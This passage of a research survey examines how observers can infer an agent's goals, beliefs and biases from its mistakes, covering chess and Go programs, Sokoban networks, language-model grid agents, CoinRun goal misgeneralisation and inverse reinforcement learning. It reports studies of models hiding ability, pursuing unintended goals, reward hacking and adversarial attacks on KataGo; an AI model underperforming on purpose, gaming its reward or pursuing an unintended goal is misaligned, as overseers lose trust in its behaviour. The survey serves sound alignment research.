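The same can happen in chess. Suppose a player needs only a draw to win a tournament, and so values a draw at 0.9, a win at 1 and a loss at 0. If β is 5, the player chooses a drawing move over a winning one 38% of the time. An observer who values a draw at the usual 0.5 would estimate β at 1 from these choices. The observer could detect the error by checking choices between a draw and a loss, where the player chooses the draw 99% of the time but a β of 1 predicts 62%. The rule that fits the tablebase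 data counts both kinds of blunder alike, so the observer cannot use it for this check.

Players may also set traps by choosing, among moves that lead to the same result under perfect play, one that is harder for the opponent to answer. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a move that is easier to answer could count as an error, although their definition does not count it as one. Rating moves with a program like Rybka can lead to the opposite mistake, penalising a trap that would work against a human. Kumar S cites a finding that professionals under time pressure prefer safer moves, but take more risks when they are losing. A fixed value for each position cannot capture this change in risk-taking.

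Speed can also be part of the goal, because time saved on one move can be used on later ones. Monroe and colleagues avoid some of this problem by excluding moves made after a player first has less than 30 seconds left.

Playing for fun rather than to win is harder to detect. Van Opheusden and colleagues paid their laboratory participants $12 an hour whether they won or lost, while users of the mobile game played in their free time. The mobile users' pattern weights were worse at first than the laboratory participants'. The mobile users may have known less about the game or cared less about winning, but the model has no way to represent how much a player cares about winning.

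It is wrong to assume that Maia-2 plays to win, because it was trained to match human moves, including mistakes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions where it blunders at low rating settings but finds the best move at high ones. In the lowest rating band, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time, but this rose to 82.8% in new positions after the researchers retrained only its final layer to pick the best moves. Simple tests also detected 172 chess concepts in its internal states about equally well at every rating. Its poor moves therefore understated what it could do.

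### Using a skill estimate when the goal is unknown

Regan and Haworth expect their method to work for other decisions where the options have well-defined values. When the goal is unknown, the observer doesn't have those values and can reuse only the estimate of the agent's competence.

A person's competence may change with the task. The planning depths for four in a row came from people with hours of practice. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses that model, with a depth of about five moves, to represent expert play, and contrasts it with a shallower model of how people approach games that are new to them. Anderson and colleagues' results also suggest that a person's error rate on one set of problems does little to predict their error rate on another unless the observer knows how hard both sets are.

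The form of the estimate matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose the observer summarises the agent that searches four steps by its score of 80% and treats it as a Boltzmann agent with a β of 1.29. A prize C then appears six steps away on the right. It is worth 3, but the observer doesn't know this. The agent goes left ten times in a row. If C is worth 3, the observer's model gives this record a probability of about one in 550,000, so the observer rejects the true value with great confidence. An observer who had noticed that every earlier mistake happened when B was six steps away would not reject it.

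## Do the errors of trained neural networks look like these biases?

Each bias model predicts a different pattern of mistakes, so an agent that errs only when B is six steps away reveals which bias it has. The same approach works on a trained neural policy, which is easier to study than a person because an observer can run it at as many forks as they like, change one detail at a time, and read or alter its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a choice.

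| Assumed bias | Where the network should go wrong | What should make the mistakes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Where its move would be right if its picture of the world were true | Correcting that picture |
| Limited search | Where the decisive consequence lies beyond its search | A nearer consequence, or more computation |
| Steep discounting | Where the better reward comes later | Rewards that arrive at the same time |
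| Information cost | In the direction of a habit | A larger gap in value, or more time |
| Boltzmann noise | Anywhere, but least often where a mistake costs a lot | A larger gap in value |

### Wrong moves on the right map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, for the false-belief pattern. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. Its moves were nearly always optimal on small or open grids, but only 67% were optimal in mazes without loops. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

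The researchers trained a small classifier to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. The resulting map was correct for roughly 70% of squares, missed many walls, and placed the goal and the agent less than two steps from their true positions on average.

They then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

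The paper does not compare the 57.9% with chance, which could be high. Suppose the goal lies up and to the left in open ground, so that up and left are both correct moves. If the decoded map puts the goal up and to the right, a model that picked its wrong moves at random would match the decoded map half the time. In a maze, where usually only one move is correct, it would match a third of the time when the two maps disagree. The measured share fell from 88% in nearly open grids to 37% in mazes, a pattern that chance could also produce.

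The model's moves fit the decoded map worse than the true grid, at 82.5% against about 87%, though they should fit it better if the model acted on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on the size of the grid, were right on the true one. Arghal and colleagues point out that their method reduces a blurry map to one position for the goal and one for the agent. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the moves fit the decoded maps better than the true grid, but allowing more positions also counts more moves as right, whatever their cause.

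A stronger test is to change the supposed belief and see whether the model's move changes. The researchers moved the goal or the agent in a copy of the grid, ran the model on the copy, and transplanted activations from that run into the original one. Transplants into a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Transplants into all layers at once always changed it, but that comes close to giving the model the other grid. The decoded map may therefore be a by-product that the model does not use to choose its moves.

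In another experiment, the model's mistakes look more like attempts to get a key than a bias. In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The 75% is also reported without a chance rate, and it covers few moves, because 97% of moves were right. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

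An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the model values keys. But the model may have believed that it needed a key, since the instructions said that keys open locked doors, or it may have had a habit of collecting them. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not fully suppress this association in favour of the stated goal. An observer could test for the false belief by stating in the instructions that the grid has no doors. The mistakes should then stop if a false belief caused them, but not if a habit or a liking for keys did.

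The researchers also tested the models on grids partly hidden by fog. GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps and headed for known dead ends. This resembles the behaviour of Zhu and colleagues' forgetful agent, but the models had been given the full history of moves. Their written reasoning was mostly about the current position and almost never mentioned earlier moves.

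### Look-ahead inside game-playing networks

A search limit can explain a network's mistakes only if the network looks ahead. A network that computes its move in a single pass might instead use rules of thumb about the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, a top chess program, without the external search it normally uses. They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not.

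Leela's activations have a separate part for each square of the board. Overwriting the part for the square where the player would move on their following turn reduced the probability of the correct first move, for example from 50% to 13%. Overwriting most other squares had much less effect. The researchers also found a single connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, that carries information from that later move back to the present one. Removing it had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the player's following move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

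Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position, so a model with one fixed search depth would describe it badly.

Networks also plan in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one bad push. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The activations for each square showed whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Altering these activations steered the network's behaviour. Its plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from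 the targets at the same time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies the weights that extend the plans in a similar network. These weights encode how each action changes a position.

This differs from the search that the earlier bias models assume. If the agent that searches four steps forward from the fork also searched four steps backward from each prize, it could find prizes up to eight steps away. An observer who assumed it only searched forward would then estimate its depth at eight.

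In an earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the network's moves about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan. Training had also encouraged the network to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. An observer who ignored the time that planning takes would mistake the pacing for noise or for a preference for those squares. Jacob and colleagues' budget model would not explain the pacing either, because it does not let the agent make extra moves to gain time to compute.

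GPT-OSS-20B seems to plan less far ahead. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. After the model had written out its reasoning, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly at best 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The model was less accurate when it was farther from the goal, as a search limit predicts. But once the researchers accounted for the grid's size and density, distance mattered only on larger grids.

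### A solution found and then dropped

Jenner and colleagues studied positions that Leela solves, so their results do not explain its mistakes. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took puzzles that Leela gets wrong and worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of hard puzzles, the right move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these "forgotten" puzzles and found that look-ahead was working normally.

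In 87% of these puzzles, the solution involved giving up a piece, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they altered the activations to make the network respond less to its opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same change also solved a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so part of the gain may come from more aggressive play in puzzles that reward it.

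The preference does not come directly from the training objective. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies the network's training targets, the search put 93% of its weight on the right move. They conclude that such positions probably never came up in training, and that the network carried over a preference that is sensible in ordinary games.

An observer who assumed that limited search caused these errors would misread them. About a fifth of the forgotten puzzles are checkmates in two, so the observer would infer that Leela cannot see even one reply ahead. Giving the program more external search would seem to confirm this, because with enough search it finds the right move, even though a lack of look-ahead did not cause the mistake.

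The information-cost model fits better if the preference for safe moves is the default. It predicts that the network should depart from this default when a lot is at stake. An observer could test this by comparing puzzles where the quiet move still wins with puzzles where it gives up the win.

### How much depth learning needs

A network may also make short-sighted mistakes because it never learned what lies further ahead. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, calculated optimal policies for 155 deterministic environments from standard benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action with the highest expected total reward if it moved at random from then on. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15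 of the other 51.

The effective horizon extends this idea. It is roughly the number of steps an agent must plan exhaustively, assuming random play after that, to identify the best action. In the earlier maze, with five junctions on the right-hand path, A worth 1 and B worth 2, going right is worth 1.06 if the agent makes every turn correctly but 0.03 if it turns at random. Leaving even one turn to chance lowers the value to 0.53, below the 0.81 for going left, so the agent has to plan through all five junctions before going right looks better.

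A network that explores at random may therefore learn to go left and look like an agent with a search limit, even if it does no searching. But a network that did learn the route could follow it without searching. The effective horizon measures how hard an environment is to learn, so it can suggest where a network's errors will occur, but it does not measure how far the network looks ahead. One way to test whether a search limit caused the errors is to give the network more computation when it acts. This may help an agent whose search stopped too soon, but it does not help a network that only repeats what it learned.

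### Classifiers that pass the inattention test

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied economists' test for rational inattention to 200 networks that sort small pictures into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and cats. For each design, they compared 20 networks that had trained for different lengths of time. Every group passed the test by a large margin.

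The test is easy to pass, as even a utility of zero for every outcome always passes. For a group of 20 networks, the model has 2,020 adjustable parameters, while the data on how often each network gives each label to each class contain only 1,800 independent numbers. The margin is also zero for networks that guess evenly among the classes, so a large margin may show little more than that the networks can classify pictures. When the model used one utility function for all 20 networks, the average margin shrank to about a twentieth of its original size.

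The inferred utilities are also unstable. For one network design, classifying a truck correctly was worth 171 and a ship 1.4. After training with a different learning-rate schedule, a truck was worth 12 and a ship 146. The data set contains equally many pictures of each class, so there is no obvious reason for either to matter more. Of the utilities that pass the test, the researchers report only the set with the smallest total, which may explain some of the variation.

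The fitted model predicted how accurate the networks would be after training on noisier pictures, with an error of at most 5.9 percentage points for any class. These predictions are useful, but they cover only how often a network errs, not which pictures it gets wrong.

Later work applies the test to language models. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a Llama-based program that grades hate speech on six levels. From 200 gradings, the method inferred that the program gained most from recognising the most toxic texts. The case for calling such a program inattentive rests partly on an analogy between attention in neural networks, which weights parts of the input, and human attention, which is scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results from economic rationality tests on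 language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends using the tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

### Mistakes that none of the models predicts

KataGo plays Go better than any person, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat it more than 97% of the time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). These opponents win by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same method beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it too.

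The bias models would not have predicted these blunders. An observer who fitted β to KataGo's ordinary games would get a very high value and give the blunders almost no probability. KataGo was playing at superhuman settings, so its search was not shallow in general. After the losses, an observer could say that KataGo has false beliefs about certain positions, but its ordinary games would not have revealed which ones. The same would be true of an agent that turned right at every fork anyone had tested, and turned left only when three pebbles lay in a row on the path.

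The Go program KataGo stayed vulnerable even after training against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including a different type of network. One defended program resisted the original attack but lost to a slight variation of it. The attacker needed 8% of the computation used for the defence.

Neural networks sometimes work well in unfamiliar situations. The Sokoban network that paces also worked on puzzles much larger than those it was trained on. In other cases, a network remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

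Attacks can also test a bias model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies networks that learned chess from written sequences of moves, and searches for legal moves that lead them to reply illegally. One attack picks the move after which the board decoded from the network's activations differs most from the real board. If false beliefs about the board cause the illegal replies, this attack should produce more of them than random legal moves do. That would be better evidence than a match between illegal moves and the decoded board, because the attacker chooses where the decoded board will be wrong.

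### Comparing models on the same moves

No study seems to have fitted models of belief, search, time preference and information cost to the same network and compared how well they predict its mistakes in new situations. The closest study is *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, which compares four accounts of how 13 language models use their own search. The models played four in a row on the 4-by-9 board that van Opheusden and colleagues used with people. Another language model turned their written reasoning into a tree of moves and replies.

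All four accounts score positions by the patterns on the board and choose moves with the Boltzmann rule. The full-tree account carries values back from the deepest positions the model wrote about. The myopic account scores only the position after the model's own move. The third gives deeper positions a fitted weight between 0 and 1, and the fourth does not use the tree.

The myopic account fit every language model's moves better than the full-tree account did. When the two predicted different moves and one of them was right, the myopic account was right 1,236 times and the full-tree account 512 times. The fitted weight on deeper positions was close to zero for every model, though it rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of them under a more general way of scoring positions. In a test on simulated choices, the method identified the account that had produced them for 12 of the 13 models.

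An experiment on three of the models supports this result. When the researchers deleted the reasoning about the chosen move and had the model choose again, it switched to a different move 32% to 60% of the time. Restoring only the passages about the model's own next move lowered that rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the passages about the opponent's replies lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

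These results match limited search better than anything in the chess or Sokoban networks does, but limited search may not be the cause. The researchers suggest that a language model may become unreliable at tracking the board several moves ahead. In that case, ignoring its own deeper search would be sensible, and the bias would lie in its beliefs about future positions. They also suggest that it may never have learned to carry values back through the search tree. The language models date from 2025, so newer ones may use their search differently.

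The study fits and scores each account on all of a model's moves, good and bad. A comparison aimed at mistakes would have to score the mistakes separately. On Arghal and colleagues' grids, an observer who always predicted an optimal move would be right about 87% of the time but would explain none of the errors.

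## Does modelling bias help recover a trained network's goal?

When a network passes up a reward, the reward may not be its goal, it may have failed to locate the reward, or it may be repeating what worked in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the network learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

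This is a case of goal misgeneralisation. A failure of capability would look different, because the character would die or get stuck.

### Three explanations of the missed coin

At least three planner-reward pairs fit the network's behaviour on the training levels:

- The reward is for reaching the end of the level, and the planner is close to optimal.
- The reward is for the coin, and the planner is close to optimal but wrongly believes that the coin is always at the end.
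- The reward is for the coin, and the planner follows a habit of moving right and dodging whatever is in the way. If the habit is strong enough, any other reward fits as well.

A helper who accepted the first explanation would clear the way to the wall, while one who accepted either of the others would fetch the coin. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to the ambiguity that Amin and Singh found in inverse reinforcement learning, where two rewards match in every environment the observer has seen but differ elsewhere.

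The same thing can happen at the fork. Suppose a network trains on forks where B is always on the right, and the researchers then swap the prizes. The network still goes right and gets A, although B is now two steps away on the left. With A worth 1, B worth 2 and β at 5, the Boltzmann rule gives a 0.4% chance of turning right, so an observer who allows only for noise soon concludes that the network does not want B. But a network that still believed B was on the right would go right 78% of the time. Allowing for a false belief therefore makes the goal less certain until the observer tests the belief.

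The table gives the behaviour that each explanation predicts in three tests.

| Test | Wants the end of the level | Wants the coin, expects it at the end | Habit of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in plain view before the end | Ignores it | Fetches it, if it recognises coins | Ignores it |
| End wall that the character can walk through | Stops there, unless it wants to get as far right as possible | Stops there | Keeps going |
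| Route to the end that runs left for a while | Takes it | Takes it | Pushes right and gets stuck |

In the first test, with randomly placed coins, the network mostly ignored the coins. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with a network trained on 100,000 levels. That network got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the paper suggests that the difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their network missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it, so they cannot rule out a weak attraction to coins.

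Langosco and colleagues also ran the second test. The network reached the permeable wall 114 times and walked through it every time. This rules out the wall as the goal and counts against the explanation that the network believes the coin is beside the wall. It does not show whether the network has the goal of getting as far right as possible or only a habit of moving right, which the third test would show. They describe "move right" as the network's objective, but their CoinRun results fit a habit equally well.

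Another of their experiments is harder to explain by habit. A network learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it still went to that corner. Each maze needs a different route, so a fixed preference for some direction would not be enough to reach the corner.

Some ambiguity about a network's goal does not come from bias. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Yellow things" and "lines" had described the training goal equally well, and no model of the network's errors would have revealed which one it had learned.

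### What an observer can do with a network

An observer can also look inside a network, as Arghal and colleagues did with their decoded maps. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training. They gave it 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no detectable difference. But the estimate peaked just before the permeable wall, while the network's actions moved the character through it. A network's internal value estimate can therefore suggest a different goal from its behaviour.

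An observer could also train many similar networks on known rewards and use them to learn how such networks plan. This would supply the known rewards that the algorithm of Shah and colleagues needs but lacked in practice. But the observer knows only which reward trained each network, which may differ from the goal the network pursues. If the observer labelled the CoinRun network as pursuing the coin, the learned planner would run past coins when given that goal, and the observer would then conclude that networks that run past coins are pursuing them.

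Varied training would make the labels more reliable. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. But networks trained this way may make different mistakes from the one the observer wants to understand.

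The observer's other standard tool, the assumption that the agent is close to optimal, is weakest in the situations that best distinguish between possible goals. Training improves a network's behaviour in the situations it encounters during training. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so near-optimal behaviour there fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. Moving the coin makes the two goals require different behaviour, but training did not directly improve the network's performance on either goal in the new levels.

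A trained network can stay competent outside its training environment, and an observer can test whether it has. Langosco and colleagues did this on a small grid by comparing two explanations of a path: an agent heading for some square, or a "device" following a fixed rule without a goal. The probability that the policy was an agent was 0.9999 for one that went to where the goal had been in training, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The test supports treating a misgeneralising network as competent, but it needs a list of possible goals and becomes intractable in large environments.

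### How much behaviour in training reveals

An observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do when its environment changes, even if the observer knows the agent's goal, the agent maximises it perfectly, and the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions in training are right. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much the observer can still infer.

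In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called P and Q. Its developers want to use it on people who also take a drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at one particular level. In training, 40% of patients had that level. P worked for all of them and Q for half, which contributes 0.2 to P's lead in overall success rate. The training data do not show how the treatments would work for the other 60% at the new level. P might work for all of them and Q for none, or the reverse. The AI could therefore believe that P's overall success rate is anywhere from 0.4 below Q's to 0.8 above it. Each of these beliefs fits everything it did in training, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

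The observer can rule out a choice only if some other choice is better under every belief that fits the training behaviour. The rarer the new condition was in training, the wider the range of possible beliefs. The original CoinRun training never put the coin in the middle of the level, so in this theory the observer can learn nothing from the training behaviour about what the network expects there.

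Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the training data can be slightly wrong, the range for P's lead widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI has learned a substitute for health that agrees with true health at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to health, the range is −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. They also consider an agent that notices a difference between two options only if it exceeds some threshold. The observer can then rule out a choice only if another choice beats it by more than that threshold.

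In these examples, allowing for error makes the agent harder to predict, which is a reason to measure a bias instead of merely allowing for it. The results do not show whether a specific bias model does better than noise, because each range covers the worst case.

If the observer does not know the goal either, the trade-off between goals and beliefs returns. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) argues that a theory predicting a system's goals from its training would be an important advance.

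### Learning beliefs from goals the observer sets

Many networks take instructions, so an observer can set the goal and infer the network's beliefs from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this inference is possible for any agent that competently achieves a wide enough range of goals, whatever its internal design.

Their method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose the observer wants to know how likely the agent thinks it is to slip on the icy right-hand path. The observer tells the agent to cross the ice 100 times, and to use its first move to commit to either at most 60 slips or more than 60. A competent agent commits to the outcome it thinks is more likely. The observer repeats this with other numbers in place of 60, and the number at which the agent's choice flips reveals its estimate.

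If P is the true probability of an outcome, n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error of the extracted estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.7, n at 101 and δ at 0.2, the error is at most 0.07. The bound shrinks as n grows, even for an agent that usually fails. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The extracted model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

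An agent that passes these tests cannot have badly wrong beliefs about common events in that environment, so the observer can largely rule out false beliefs as an explanation of its behaviour there. Richens and colleagues also describe a version that assumes only that the agent plans fairly well by its own model of the world. The same algorithm then returns the agent's subjective dynamics T̂, including any mistakes. The observer could use T̂ to infer a goal that nobody had set, as Reddy and colleagues did with simulated people.

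The method is limited for goal recovery because it needs an agent that pursues the goals it is given, and the CoinRun network is given none. Richens and colleagues also prove that, for agents that care only about the next step, nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from the policy. They assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which rules out false beliefs about what lies behind a building, as in the food-truck example.

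### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Before asking which goal a system has, an observer may want to know whether any goal explains its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. They use the Boltzmann rule with soft values as the planner. With n possible actions at each step, the score for a given goal is

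max_β E[ Σ_t (log π_β(a_t | s_t) + log n) ]

For example, a mouse that can go left or right and heads towards its cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

The planner includes no bias, which can lower the score of an agent that pursues its goal as well as it can. In the earlier example, the agent searches four steps, A is worth 1, B is worth 3, and B is near enough to find on 80% of visits. The best-fitting Boltzmann rule has a β of about 1.6 and gives a score of 0.28. A planner that searches four steps would predict every choice and give a score of 0.69.

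A bias can also reverse the result. If B is worth 2 and always six steps away, the same agent always goes left and also scores 0.69, because β may be negative. The formula treats the agent as deliberately avoiding the better path. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure scores avoiding a goal the same as pursuing it, and suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. The agent at the fork would then score −0.69, although it would take B if it could find it.

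When the goal is unknown, the method searches for the one that predicts best. In a test on a grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four. The optimal policy went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. Similarly, in CoinRun, "go right" explains the behaviour better than the reward that produced it. The researchers warn that the score can change when the environment does, and that they must leave the system's own actions out of the possible goals, because otherwise every deterministic policy gets the top score, for the same reason that the greedy pair fits any behaviour.

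Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, replace noise with measured ability. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result at that level of ability − random result)

On this scale, the agent that searches four steps scores 1, because it does as well as its search allows.

Researchers tested language models in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring heights with a noisy tool. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers that a model with those errors would build if it always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

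Most models performed worse than their abilities allowed. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed below its abilities. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

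This is the closest of these measures to a bias model, since it uses simple tasks to predict performance on harder ones. But Everitt and colleagues take the goal from the prompt rather than infer it, and they acknowledge that training may also have taught the models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A low score could therefore reflect any of a second goal, a penalty for gathering information, or a failure to apply a skill. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behaviour or internal states.

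### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Researchers have also tried to recover the rewards that shaped language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier. They then fitted a reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained models higher than toxic text from the original ones.

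The inferred rewards classified toxic sentences with accuracies of 84% and 89%. When the researchers trained new models on these rewards, the 70-million-parameter model's rate of toxic output on one test was 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after the original training and 12.4% before it. For the larger model, the rates were 22.3%, 22.2% and 23.7% respectively. The fitting data already separated toxic from non-toxic text, so it contained much of the information the method was meant to recover. The method also produced several rewards that classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores.

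Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They treat a whole reply as one action and assume that the trained model's preferences between replies follow the Boltzmann rule at a fixed temperature. They add data in rounds and check whether the distribution narrows. Widening warns of conflicting data or a wrong model. Narrowing is weaker evidence that the data and model are sound, because an observer who mistakes a systematic error for noise also becomes more confident with more data. They also trained the original model on the inferred reward, and this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

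Both methods allow for inconsistent data, but neither models an explicit bias or tests whether doing so would improve the inferred reward. They also treat each reply as a single action, so they cannot represent errors of search or patience. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. It examines the inferred reward for internal features that correspond to the exploit, so it looks for errors in the reward the model learned, not in the model's planning.

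For some language models, though, the training method itself suggests a planner. The objective that Bou and colleagues use for training rewards good replies and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. This is the information-cost objective with the original model as the default. If training reached the optimum, the reward of a reply o to a prompt p would be

R(o) = (1/β) log(π(o | p) / π₀(o | p)) + a constant for that prompt

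An observer with access to both models can compute these probabilities, but no one can do this for a person. The formula separates the preferences that training added from habits inherited from the original model, whereas a Boltzmann rule that treats all replies as equally likely by default would mix them. Bou and colleagues instead fit the Boltzmann rule to pairs of replies. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the formula would count some of training's failures as preferences. The formula also describes only what training rewarded on the prompts it used. On a different kind of prompt, the model may pursue something other than what training rewarded, as the CoinRun network did when the coin moved.
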